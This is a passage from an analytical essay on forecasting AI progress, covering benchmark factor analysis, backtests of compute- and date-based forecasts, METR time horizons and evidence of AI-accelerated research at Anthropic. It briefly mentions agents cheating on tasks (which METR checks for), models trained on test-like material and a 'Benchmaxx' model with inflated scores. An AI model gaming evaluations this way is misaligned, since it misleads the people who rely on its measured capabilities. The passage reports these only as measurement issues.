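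The studies disagree partly because they used different rules for deciding how many factors to keep. The study that found one factor kept only those larger than random data would produce. Maimon and colleagues kept factors with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning more variance than a single standardised task has, and also aimed to cover 85% of the total variance. A factor that explains 75% would not meet that target on its own. The technique doesn't explain the difference, because both studies used the same form of factor analysis, which, unlike principal component analysis, sets aside variation specific to a single task. Maimon and colleagues also chose a wider range of tasks, which probably matters because ten similar benchmarks can't reveal a skill that none of them requires.

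*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) supports one general factor but finds correlations between particular benchmarks that this factor doesn't explain. For example, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA are negatively correlated after controlling for the general factor.

For forecasting, it matters more whether the factors stay the same over time. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, repeated the analysis by period on four benchmarks of knowledge, maths and programming. The first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% among those from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering). But the later period contains only four models. Four models can produce at most three components, so the largest would explain at least a third of the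 variance even if the scores were random. Saturation could also explain some of the fall, because benchmarks near their ceiling no longer separate good models. Krakauer treats the result as provisional.

Even when the factors are stable, the order of the leading models can be very uncertain. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) estimates several capabilities from models' answers to individual questions. For each capability, the rank intervals of all five top-scoring models include first place, and many span dozens or hundreds of positions.

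### Training on material that resembles the tests

Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't account for contamination, the leaking of benchmark questions into training data. Kearns suggests that using many benchmarks should average out the faults of each. This works for isolated leaks. If the score on one of ten equally weighted benchmarks is 20 points too high, the average rises by only 2, and the unusual score is easy to spot. But if a developer trains on practice material for all ten and every score rises by 20 points, the average rises by 20 too, and no score looks unusual compared with the others.

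How much training on test-like material harms a forecast depends on what the forecaster wants to predict. A model trained this way may do equally well on the next test of the same kind, so a forecast of its score could still be right, but a forecast of its usefulness at work would be too high. In an observational scaling law, such training would also look like an efficient use of compute, because the model family would have high scores for its compute. Microsoft's Phi models are an outlier of this sort, though Ruan and colleagues suggest this is instead because the recorded compute omits what Microsoft used to generate training text with other models.

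Epoch AI proposes testing models on unusual tasks that weren't in their training data, to see whether the results still follow the general factor. Outsiders can't easily design such a test because they don't know what the training data included.

### Models that are not independent observations

Psychologists looking for a general factor in people can test unrelated individuals. Krakauer points out that AI models, by contrast, are successive attempts to improve on earlier ones, with overlapping training text and developers who aim at known benchmarks. These conditions can produce a strong general factor even when the skills are unrelated.

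Two unrelated skills can be strongly correlated across models because both improve over time. Suppose each skill improves by 10 points a year for four years because developers work on both. Among models released at the same time, scores on each skill have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the two skills are uncorrelated. If releases are spread evenly over the period, the variance due to time is $40^2/12 = 133$, and the variance among models released together is 25. The correlation between the two skills across all models is then $133/158 = 0.84$, and the first principal component explains 92% of the variance. Epoch AI warns of the same effect in its own correlations, which tend to be higher for benchmarks with sparse results spread over many years.

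Two separate skills can look like a single capability factor because both improve over time. This does little harm to a forecast by date, as long as both skills keep improving. But a forecast of a new model's hard-task score from its easy-task scores would fail if the hard and easy tasks depended on different skills, because the easy-task scores would be uninformative among models of the same date. A forecaster can check for this by computing the correlations between benchmark scores among models released within narrow periods, if enough models have scores.

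Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability improves performance on everything. In a "contingent" world, developers improve many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both, but in the contingent world the general trend lasts only while developers keep investing in all of these abilities. The Claude pattern is slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since it matches Anthropic's focus on agentic coding.

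Models from the same family also provide much of the same information. Ruan and colleagues used 77 models, an average of 3.7 per family. If the errors within a family correlated at 0.8, the 77 models would estimate an average only about as precisely as 25 independent models. Consistent with this, 12 well-chosen models out of 47 were enough to reproduce the paper's main predictions about prompting techniques on GSM8K.

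Maia Polo and colleagues hid nearly a whole model family, which is a harder and more informative test than leaving out models at random. But the fit can still use other families released after the hidden one, which a forecaster at the time would not have had.

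## Backtests of forecasts from compute, release dates and capability factors

In a backtest, the forecaster uses only models released before some past date, then scores the predictions on models released afterwards. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used a backtest to compare six methods of predicting benchmark scores. Three methods start from training compute and three from release date, and each group includes methods with and without an intermediate step.

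### Six routes on 38 models

The one-step versions fit a sigmoid that converts the input directly into a score. The two-step versions use a straight line to predict a general measure of capability from the input, then a sigmoid to convert that measure into a score. Pimpale and colleagues tried two such measures, the first principal component of a model's scores on the other benchmarks and the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena is a website where people vote for whichever of two models' answers they prefer. A model gains rating points by winning these votes, and more points for beating highly rated opponents.

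The data cover 38 open models released between March 2023 and September 2024, with scores on six benchmarks. The researchers sorted the models by release date and divided them into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and then to the first three to predict the fourth. They counted errors only for frontier models, those for which no earlier model (or, for the compute routes, no model with less compute) had a higher score.

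| Intermediate step | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| First principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

These are root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large misses. An error of 0.10 corresponds to 10 percentage points.

The most accurate route had two steps and didn't use compute. Always preferring fewer steps would have led to a one-step fit with an error about one and a half times as large, while always preferring more structure might have led to compute followed by Elo, which had the largest error. Whether an extra step helped depended on the input. Going through Elo cut the error of the date forecast by about a quarter but raised the error of the compute forecast by about two-thirds.

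Part of the two-step routes' advantage may come from extra data, as it did on the OLMo ladder. Pimpale and colleagues fitted the one-step sigmoids only to frontier models. They fitted the two-step routes' sigmoid from capability to score to every available model, assuming that this relationship is the same for frontier and non-frontier models.

Compute predicted scores better than release date did in another test on the same models. This time the researchers fitted a sigmoid from each measure to the score and measured the error across all models. The error was 0.068 for the principal component, 0.080 for Elo, 0.102 for compute and 0.146 for release date. Release date does badly here because developers release large and small models at the same time, and the date doesn't distinguish them as compute does. For example, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 72 billion both came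 out in September 2024, but they scored 17% and 56% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

A comparison limited to frontier models excludes most small models, and release date then has an advantage over compute because it also reflects improvements in training methods. Llama 2 70B and DeepSeek LLM 67B are almost the same size, and each trained on 2 trillion tokens. The DeepSeek model came out about half a year later and scored 39% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 24% for Llama 2.

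### Compute adjusted for overtraining

The compute figures in this backtest are not the raw numbers of operations. Developers often train a small model on far more text than is efficient for its size, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. To correct for this, Pimpale and colleagues put each model's parameters and tokens into a published scaling law, which gave an estimated loss. They then calculated the least compute that could have reached that loss:

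$$C_{\text{opt}} = 6\,N_{\text{opt}}\,D_{\text{opt}}$$

Here $N_{\text{opt}}$ and $D_{\text{opt}}$ are the parameter and token counts that reach the same estimated loss with the least compute, and training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, used about $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. With the coefficients DeepMind published for this law in 2022, a model with 26 billion parameters and 2.3 trillion tokens would have reached the same loss with $3.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, so the adjustment halves Llama 3 8B's compute figure.

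Adjusted compute is an estimated loss expressed on another scale, so the "one-step" compute route already includes a loss estimate. Fitting scores to adjusted compute or to the estimated loss uses the same information. The adjustment can't account for better data or training methods, because the formula gives the same loss to any two models with the same numbers of parameters and tokens.

### How few models decide the ranking

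Pimpale and colleagues warn that their backtest errors are noisy because so few models are on the frontier. By their definition, their published MMLU-Pro scores include nine frontier models by release date, and only four came out late enough to be test cases. One unusual model could change the order of the three best routes. Some test periods lasted only about two months, so the backtest is also weak evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

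Lines that fit past data well didn't always forecast well. Each straight line from an input to a capability measure had an $R^2$ above 0.91 on the frontier models, including the line from compute to Elo, which led to the worst predictions.

The backtest also differs from what a forecaster could have done at the time. MMLU-Pro came out in June 2024, so nobody could have fitted a curve to its scores at the start of that year. The comparison also left out 13 of the 51 models in the published table because they had no figure for training tokens, which the compute routes need. Someone forecasting from release dates could have used all 51.

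### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast how well AI agents would do on three benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real Python projects, and Cybench has 40 challenges from computer-security competitions. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a human expert baseline gets 1.

They used the method that forecasts from release date through Elo, which had come second in the backtest, because developers no longer disclosed training compute for most leading models. Many of those models also lacked the benchmark scores needed to calculate a principal component.

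Elicitation is the effort that goes into getting the best performance out of a model, and the researchers made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. For low elicitation, they ran 17 models in one simple program that gave the models a command line, Python and a file editor. For high elicitation, they added the best results from public leaderboards. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the SWE-bench Verified problems in the simple program and 62% in the best public one.

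Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the best scores on all three benchmarks at the end of 2025. The low SWE-bench forecast needs a different comparison. The closest is Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, which runs nearly every model in the same minimal program with only a command line. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from November 2025, each scored 76.4% on it. Willison reports that Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% on a similar leaderboard run by the benchmark's developers.

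| Benchmark and elicitation | Forecast for January 2026 | Result at the end of 2025 | Forecast minus result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, low | 54% | 76.4% | −22 points |
| SWE-bench Verified, high | 87% | 80.9% | +6 points |
| Cybench, low | 55% | no close match | |
| Cybench, high | 66% | 82% | −16 points |
| RE-Bench, low | 0.73 | 1.13 | −0.40 |

The high SWE-bench forecast is the easiest to score, because the forecast and the actual score both refer to the best result from any set-up. The low forecast missed by much more, even though the Vals AI program gives models fewer tools than the one Pimpale and colleagues used. The two forecasts implied that elicitation would still add 33 points, but the actual difference was about 5.

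Reasoning models probably explain much of this, because they depend less on an elaborate program around them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 shows that the model's SWE-bench accuracy varies with the number of tokens it produces. Pimpale and colleagues did not include growth in the computation used to produce tokens in their method, and warned that their forecasts might therefore be too low.

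The program a model runs in still affects some models' scores. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports tests on a related set of programming problems. GPT-5 scored 25 points higher in OpenAI's own coding program than with a bare command line. For the later GPT-5.4, the gap was 4 points.

Published Cybench results differ in how many challenges and attempts they include. Anthropic reports 76.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it used 37 of the 40 challenges and counted a challenge as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. Counting the three missing challenges as failures would lower the score to 71%. The 55% forecast's 16-point miss is therefore approximate, and none of these runs used the simple program on which the forecast was based.

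RE-Bench is the hardest to compare. The score of 1.13 comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and the tasks have different maximum scores. By Epoch AI's estimates of those maximums, the highest possible average is 1.82 on all seven tasks and between 1.54 and 2.03 on five, depending on which five. The starting points also differ. Epoch AI lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0.61, but it scored at most 0.51 in the data behind the forecast. That difference of 0.1 is too small to explain a miss of 0.4. Pimpale and colleagues had expected agents to reach the expert baseline around December 2026.

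The three percentage forecasts with a usable comparison have a root-mean-square error of about 0.16, compared with 0.095 for the same route in the backtest. These forecasts were made a year ahead rather than a few months, and they were for agent tasks, which the backtest did not include. Elo also leaves out much of what makes a good agent. In the data behind the forecasts, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had Elo ratings of 1285 and 1284, but solved 21% and 33% of the SWE-bench problems in the same program.

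People did about as well as the fitted curves on two of the benchmarks and much better on the third. Epoch AI analysed a survey of 421 forecasters, whose median forecasts for the end of 2025 were 88% on SWE-bench Verified, 62% on Cybench and 1.1 on RE-Bench. Some respondents had an advantage on SWE-bench because OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from 55% to 72% while the survey was open.

The low-elicitation forecast did even worse on dates. It gave January 2028 as the date for reaching 90% on SWE-bench Verified, but ten models had passed that score in Vals AI's minimal program by September 2026. The high-elicitation forecast was March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027.

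### Overall scores and single tasks

An earlier backtest, David Owen's 2023 study for Epoch AI, gave forecasters more reason to rely on compute. It covered 36 model sizes across 11 architectures and a 100,000-fold range of compute. Owen converted each model's estimated loss into the same kind of adjusted compute that Pimpale and colleagues later used. He then fitted a sigmoid to the scores of the models with less compute and used it to predict the scores of those with more.

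Predictions of overall scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard were off by an average of 6 percentage points when extended across a tenfold increase in compute. Errors grew as the predictions extended further, and the method did poorly when all the models in the fit had low scores. Scores on single tasks were much harder to predict. More than half of the tasks had errors below 10%, but some had far larger errors, especially multiple-choice tasks. The predictions still beat both chance and a simple average for each task.

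Overall scores are easier to predict partly because independent errors on single tasks largely cancel out in the average. Sudden improvements on single tasks also blend into a smooth curve if they happen at different levels of compute. But a good forecast of the average may be of little use to a safety team that needs to know when models will acquire a particular dangerous skill.

Owen held out models by compute rather than release date, so the fit could include models released after the ones it predicted. The study therefore tested whether scores follow compute, not whether anyone could have forecast them in advance.

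### The best score that a given amount of compute can buy

A developer with a fixed budget may want to know what a good training recipe can achieve with it, not what the typical model scores. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, estimates the score that 98% of models with a given amount of compute fall below:

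$$q(C) = y_0 + L\,\sigma(a + \beta \log_{10} C)$$

The curve rises from a floor of $y_0$ to a ceiling of $y_0 + L$. To make it follow the top of the data, the fitting procedure penalises a curve that lies below a model's score 49 times as heavily as one that lies above it by the same amount.

The researchers chose the 98th percentile over the maximum because a few scores are suspiciously high. One model with "Benchmaxx" in its name, built on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, got 83% on BIG-Bench Hard, while the next-best model with the same base got 36%.

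To test whether the boundary lasts, they divided models from the Open LLM Leaderboard into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted a curve to the models in each period and applied it to those in the next. If the boundary still holds, about 98% of the newer models should score below it. The actual share was within 2 percentage points of that on BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR (a test of multi-step reasoning).

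The boundary moved on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions. Too many newer models scored above the old boundary, mainly in the earliest comparison. The researchers also tested 2,400 models from outside the leaderboard, released up to March 2026. The old boundaries held for most tasks, but again not for MATH Level 5, where the gains were mostly among models with a lot of compute.

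MATH Level 5 and IFEval are also the two benchmarks on which post-training raised scores most. The compute figures exclude post-training, which is a likely reason those two boundaries moved. This suggests that a curve based on pretraining compute will go out of date fastest for the skills that developers improve through post-training.

A separate fit by model size shows much larger changes. For models with 13 billion parameters, the boundary rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the earliest and latest dates in the data. The MMLU-Pro boundary could still be stable for a given amount of compute, because developers have trained newer models of the same size on more text, which takes more compute.

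The test is less demanding than a forecast of the next frontier model. It covers only amounts of compute that appear in both the earlier and the later period, so it doesn't check predictions for models that used more compute than those in the fit. Its accuracy measure also depends on how many models exceed the boundary, not by how much. If 4% of models are above it instead of 2%, the error is 2 percentage points whether those models exceed it by 1 point or by 20.

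Using compute instead of a constant boundary reduced the average error in this share from 3.6 to 2.2 percentage points. The constant boundary ignored release dates as well as compute, so the result doesn't show that compute predicts better than a trend over time.

### When compute and the date rise together

These backtests come from years in which developers kept raising the compute of their largest models. Suppose capability $\theta$ depends on the logarithm of compute, $c$, and on training methods that improve steadily with time $t$:

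$$\theta = bc + gt$$

If compute also grows steadily, so that $c = rt$, the same record fits either input perfectly:

$$\theta = (br + g)\,t = \left(b + \frac{g}{r}\right)c$$

Each fit combines both effects into the estimated effect of its own input. The fits make identical predictions as long as compute keeps growing at the same rate, so backtests from such a period cannot distinguish them.

The two approaches give different forecasts when compute growth changes. Suppose a capability index rises by 14 points a year, 8 from compute and 6 from better methods, and that methods keep improving at the same pace regardless of compute.

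| Growth in compute | Actual yearly gain | Date forecast | Compute forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Half as fast | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| Stopped | 6 | 14 | 0 |

Real models don't follow the two trends exactly, which helps forecasters separate the effects of release date and compute, but often not by much. If release date and the logarithm of compute correlate at 0.95, the variance of each estimated effect is about ten times what it would be if the two were uncorrelated.

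*One Capability or Many?* (2026) illustrates how unstable such estimates can be. Among 58 models with known compute, adjusting every benchmark for release date lowered the leading capability factor's share of the common variance by 16.5 percentage points, but adjusting for both date and compute lowered it by only 9.3 points.

Models whose compute is unusual for their release date are the most informative for comparing forecasts from compute with forecasts from dates. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. A forecast from the date would have done well on that pair, but one from compute alone would have put GPT-5 well behind. A backtest could score such models separately if their compute is known.

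Compute estimates are usually unavailable for the newest models. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) examined 62 selected AI systems and found no compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed release from 2026. Only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a time horizon from METR, too few to run a comparison like Pimpale and colleagues' on time horizons.

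Researchers can still estimate the effect of compute by comparing models of different sizes from the same family, which are trained in nearly the same way. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) does this with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

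## Extending frontier time horizons and capability indices

Without compute figures for the newest models, people who forecast frontier AI mostly extend the trend in either METR's time horizon or a capability index like Epoch AI's. Both trends may have become steeper since 2024, so a forecast depends heavily on which years the forecaster uses to fit the trend.

### From task results to a doubling time

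METR runs each agent six times on every task in its suite, checks the successes for cheating, and fits the usual S-curve to the results. In the notation of Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, agent $j$ succeeds on a task that takes a person time $t$ with probability

$$p_j(t) = \sigma(\alpha_j - \beta_j \log_2 t)$$

The probability is 50% when the expression in brackets is zero, so the 50% horizon is $2^{\alpha_j/\beta_j}$. If $\alpha_j$ is 4.2 and $\beta_j$ is 0.6, with time in minutes, the horizon is $2^7$, or 128 minutes. For a probability of 80%, the expression must equal 1.39, so the 80% horizon is about 26 minutes.

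METR uses release dates only after this fit, when it draws the trend line through the logarithms of the horizons. The doubling time is the inverse of that line's slope. A doubling time of $d$ months multiplies the horizon by $2^{12/d}$ in a year, so a 7-month doubling gives 3.3 times and a 3.6-month doubling gives 10 times.

METR chose an exponential trend because it fit the data for models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve. METR doesn't fit an S-curve because growth hasn't yet slowed, and small differences in the early data would imply very different ceilings.

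METR's human completion times are rough estimates. METR usually has about four attempts per task and averages the successful ones, but for 29% of tasks it uses an expert's estimate instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If all human times are too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time would change if the people timed on the hard tasks were more skilled than those timed on the easy ones, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

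Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a human, and found that the curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models crossed the flat stretch between 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and early 2025, so some of the rapid growth in horizons measured over those years probably overstates how much the models improved.

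### The years and tasks behind each figure

The seven-month figure comes from Kwa and colleagues, who measured the trend from 2019 to early 2025 and noted that it might have sped up towards the end. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated 14 of the 33 models. It gives several doubling times. For each, the last two columns below show the implied growth over a year and the implied horizon at the end of 2026, if the trend starts from five hours in late November 2025.

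| Years fitted | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon at end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | Old | 196 days | 3.6 times | 20 hours |
| From 2023 | Old | 165 days | 4.6 times | 26 hours |
| From 2023 | New | 131 days | 6.9 times | 40 hours |
| From 2024 | Old | 109 days | 10 times | 62 hours |
| From 2024 | New | 89 days | 17 times | 110 hours |

METR still describes 196 days as seven months, though it is closer to six and a half. Replacing the old estimates with the new ones where they existed didn't change the doubling time for the period since 2019. But METR hadn't rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so the early estimates are the same in both versions.

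Changing the tasks made a large difference to the trend from 2023 onwards. The estimated time horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while that of Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320. In the 32 months between those two models, the time horizon doubled 5.7 times on the old tasks and 6.5 times on the new ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so have a slightly different trend.

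In their update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, roughly half the original seven. The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The new doubling time is about 110 days, which lies between the January estimates of 131 days from 2023 onward and 89 days from 2024 onward. The drop from seven months to 3.6 therefore doesn't show that progress sped up during 2026. Most of the difference was already visible in the January estimates that left out the slower early years.

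### How forecasts from the line have fared

On 14 January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted the longest 50% time horizon that any model would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by December. Cotra set a higher median of 24 hours because growth might have sped up. The 20th percentile was 15 hours and the 80th was 40.

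Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, and METR measured its time horizon at about 12 hours, half the level predicted for the end of the year, with ten months to go. By March, Cotra's guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours, if it could still be measured. The 12-hour estimate is uncertain because the error margins are wide near the top of METR's task suite, but Cotra also pointed out that the model had at least once solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours.

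Cotra's error came mostly from the choice of which years to fit the trend to. The trend since 2024, measured on the old tasks, already implied about 62 hours. Two weeks after the forecast, *Time Horizon 1.1* raised that figure to 110 hours, close to Cotra's revised guess. The argument for fitting to the longer period was that it had more data, because the 2024 speed-up originally rested on only six models, according to *METR Time Horizons*. Anyone extending a trend has to choose between a noisy recent slope and a steadier one that may be out of date, and the method provides no rule for choosing.

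Adding a theory about causes doesn't reliably help. Early in 2025, a plausible argument for unusually fast progress was that developers were about to use far more compute for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. In August, Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that this argument might have meant an eight-hour horizon by then. GPT-5 had just scored 2 hours 18 minutes on the tasks then in use, so the eight-hour scenario was too high by a factor of 3.5. Extending the seven-month doubling trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model in March 2025, gives about 1 hour 35 minutes, which is too low by a factor of 1.4.

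*METR Time Horizons* used a related argument to predict a slowdown. It put growth at ten times a year early in 2026 and expected the rate to fall back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. While that share is small, a developer can increase spending on reinforcement learning much faster than the total budget, but not indefinitely. A line fitted to dates could not have produced this prediction. The November doubling time still corresponds to ten times a year, so the slowdown hadn't appeared by then, but the predicted period has another year left.

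### A steeper line at Anthropic

The strongest evidence that the slope has recently changed comes from inside one company, Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

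The public part of the case relies on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only the weaker part of the argument.

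The public data also don't settle the shape of the change. Mowshowitz (2026) accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos, a larger model from spring 2026, with the same slope before and after. The unreleased models in METR's data rule out a jump with no change in slope. But dprkay (2026) redrew the chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted well.

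Next year's forecast depends on whether scores jumped once, began rising faster, or both. dprkay gives the new trend as 29 points a year, which makes the old one about 15. If only the slope changed, the forecast is a gain of 29 points. If there was also a jump, as dprkay estimates, the forecast is about 25, and if there was only a jump, it is about 15.

### More compute, AI help or selective measurement

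In spring 2026, when Mythos was the only point above the line, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* listed four possible explanations: a fluke, an unusually large increase in training compute, general agentic skills that make ever longer tasks easier, and AI help with research. Todd thought the first two most plausible. Mythos cost users about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggested a model about five times larger, and Anthropic could hardly repeat such an increase every few months.

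Later data have weakened both. Several models now lie above the old line, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance now accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

A trend line fitted to scores over time could not have led to that conclusion. Suppose the invented index from the backtests, which gained 8 points a year from compute and 6 from better methods, now gains 28 a year. Compute's contribution may have risen from 8 to 22, or that of methods from 6 to 20, and the trend line would be the same in both cases. If compute then grows at its old rate, the index gains 14 points a year in the first case and 28 in the second. A forecaster can tell the cases apart by plotting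 the index against compute, because new models rise above the old line only if methods are improving faster. This requires compute figures, which METR had for Anthropic but the public does not have.

Better methods can also come from more or better human researchers, so even a compute model doesn't show that AI was responsible. It helps to check how large the effect would have to be. In the invented example, methods have to contribute more than three times as much as before to double overall progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, puts this multiple at an estimated 2.5 to 3 for Anthropic. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the speedup in discovering better methods. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that this requires 4 to 9 times as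 much effective labour, and perhaps 10 because the easier ideas have already been found.

That is a large effect to expect from AI assistance. In the spring, Todd cited an outside estimate that AI had multiplied researchers' productivity at Anthropic by only 1.6, enough to speed up overall progress by a factor of about 1.2. According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff now informally report a productivity multiplier of about 12, but Todd notes that software engineers in an earlier METR study greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

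METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tried to measure directly how much AI helps with research. It randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This supports the idea that newer models help researchers more, though the task was one where progress is easy to measure. Because both groups had AI, the study doesn't show how much AI helps compared with working without it.

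Selective measurement could also steepen the trend line. The estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration is Anthropic's scores catching up with its models' true capabilities.

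The choice of tasks also affects whether progress appears to speed up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. It found no speedup on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark in which models can't use external tools, though there was too little early data for a firm conclusion. Mythos appeared to be on trend on Epoch AI's index, but on Anthropic's it represented six months of progress in two months. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index gives more weight to agentic and coding tasks.

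Trend forecasters can investigate selective measurement without compute data by extending several series for different tasks and developers and checking whether they all bend. With enough later models, they can also distinguish a jump from a lasting change in slope. They cannot separate the effects of compute and AI help, because both make the line steeper.

### Twelve minutes at work

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extended time horizons are weak evidence about real work. Naam takes the length of task that AI completes with 80% success from data that OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. Naam compares these figures with horizons estimated from capability-index scores, using the past relation between the index and METR's measure.

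For 1 September 2026, this conversion gives the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies workplace horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam compares the companies' figures with estimates for the same models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. These are fairer comparisons, because the larger ratios also include the gap between the best models and the ones the companies measured.

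METR's own account of its method gives reasons to expect a gap. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria that a computer can check, and agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. It also times people who are new to the task, whereas an employee who knows the code may finish much sooner. If a newcomer needs an hour for what an employee does in 12 minutes, that alone accounts for a factor of five.

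Naam also responds to three objections: that the capability index may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some workplace tasks are impossible. The second is hard to settle because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data. The third could matter a lot at 80% success. Todd gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 14 hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. Suppose 15% of workplace tasks can't be done at all, for instance because the request is mistaken or the model lacks necessary access. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, the model must then succeed on 94% of the possible ones. On the same logistic curve, its 80% horizon drops from an hour to about 4 minutes, while its 50% horizon only halves to 7 hours. Impossible tasks could therefore explain much of a 33-fold gap without the model being any worse at the tasks it can do.

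However, impossible tasks can't explain all the evidence from real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on work that Epoch AI's staff do. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index, met the standard expected of an employee. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment, and METR's staff found that none of the evaluations AI models designed for them were useful, as Newsroom America reports. But where progress is easy to verify, agents complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). The workplace figures average over both kinds of work.

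Forecasters can correct for a constant gap by adding a fixed delay to the benchmark forecast. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so workplace horizons would reach any given length 18 months after benchmark horizons if both doubled every 3.6 months, or almost three years after if both doubled every 7 months. Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the extended trend from June to October 2026. This is only four months of data from one company, and the mix of work may have changed as staff gave the models harder jobs. But if the difference in growth persists, a fixed delay will not be enough to forecast useful work from benchmarks, and forecasters will have to extend the workplace series itself.

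## What benchmark ceilings do to extrapolated scores

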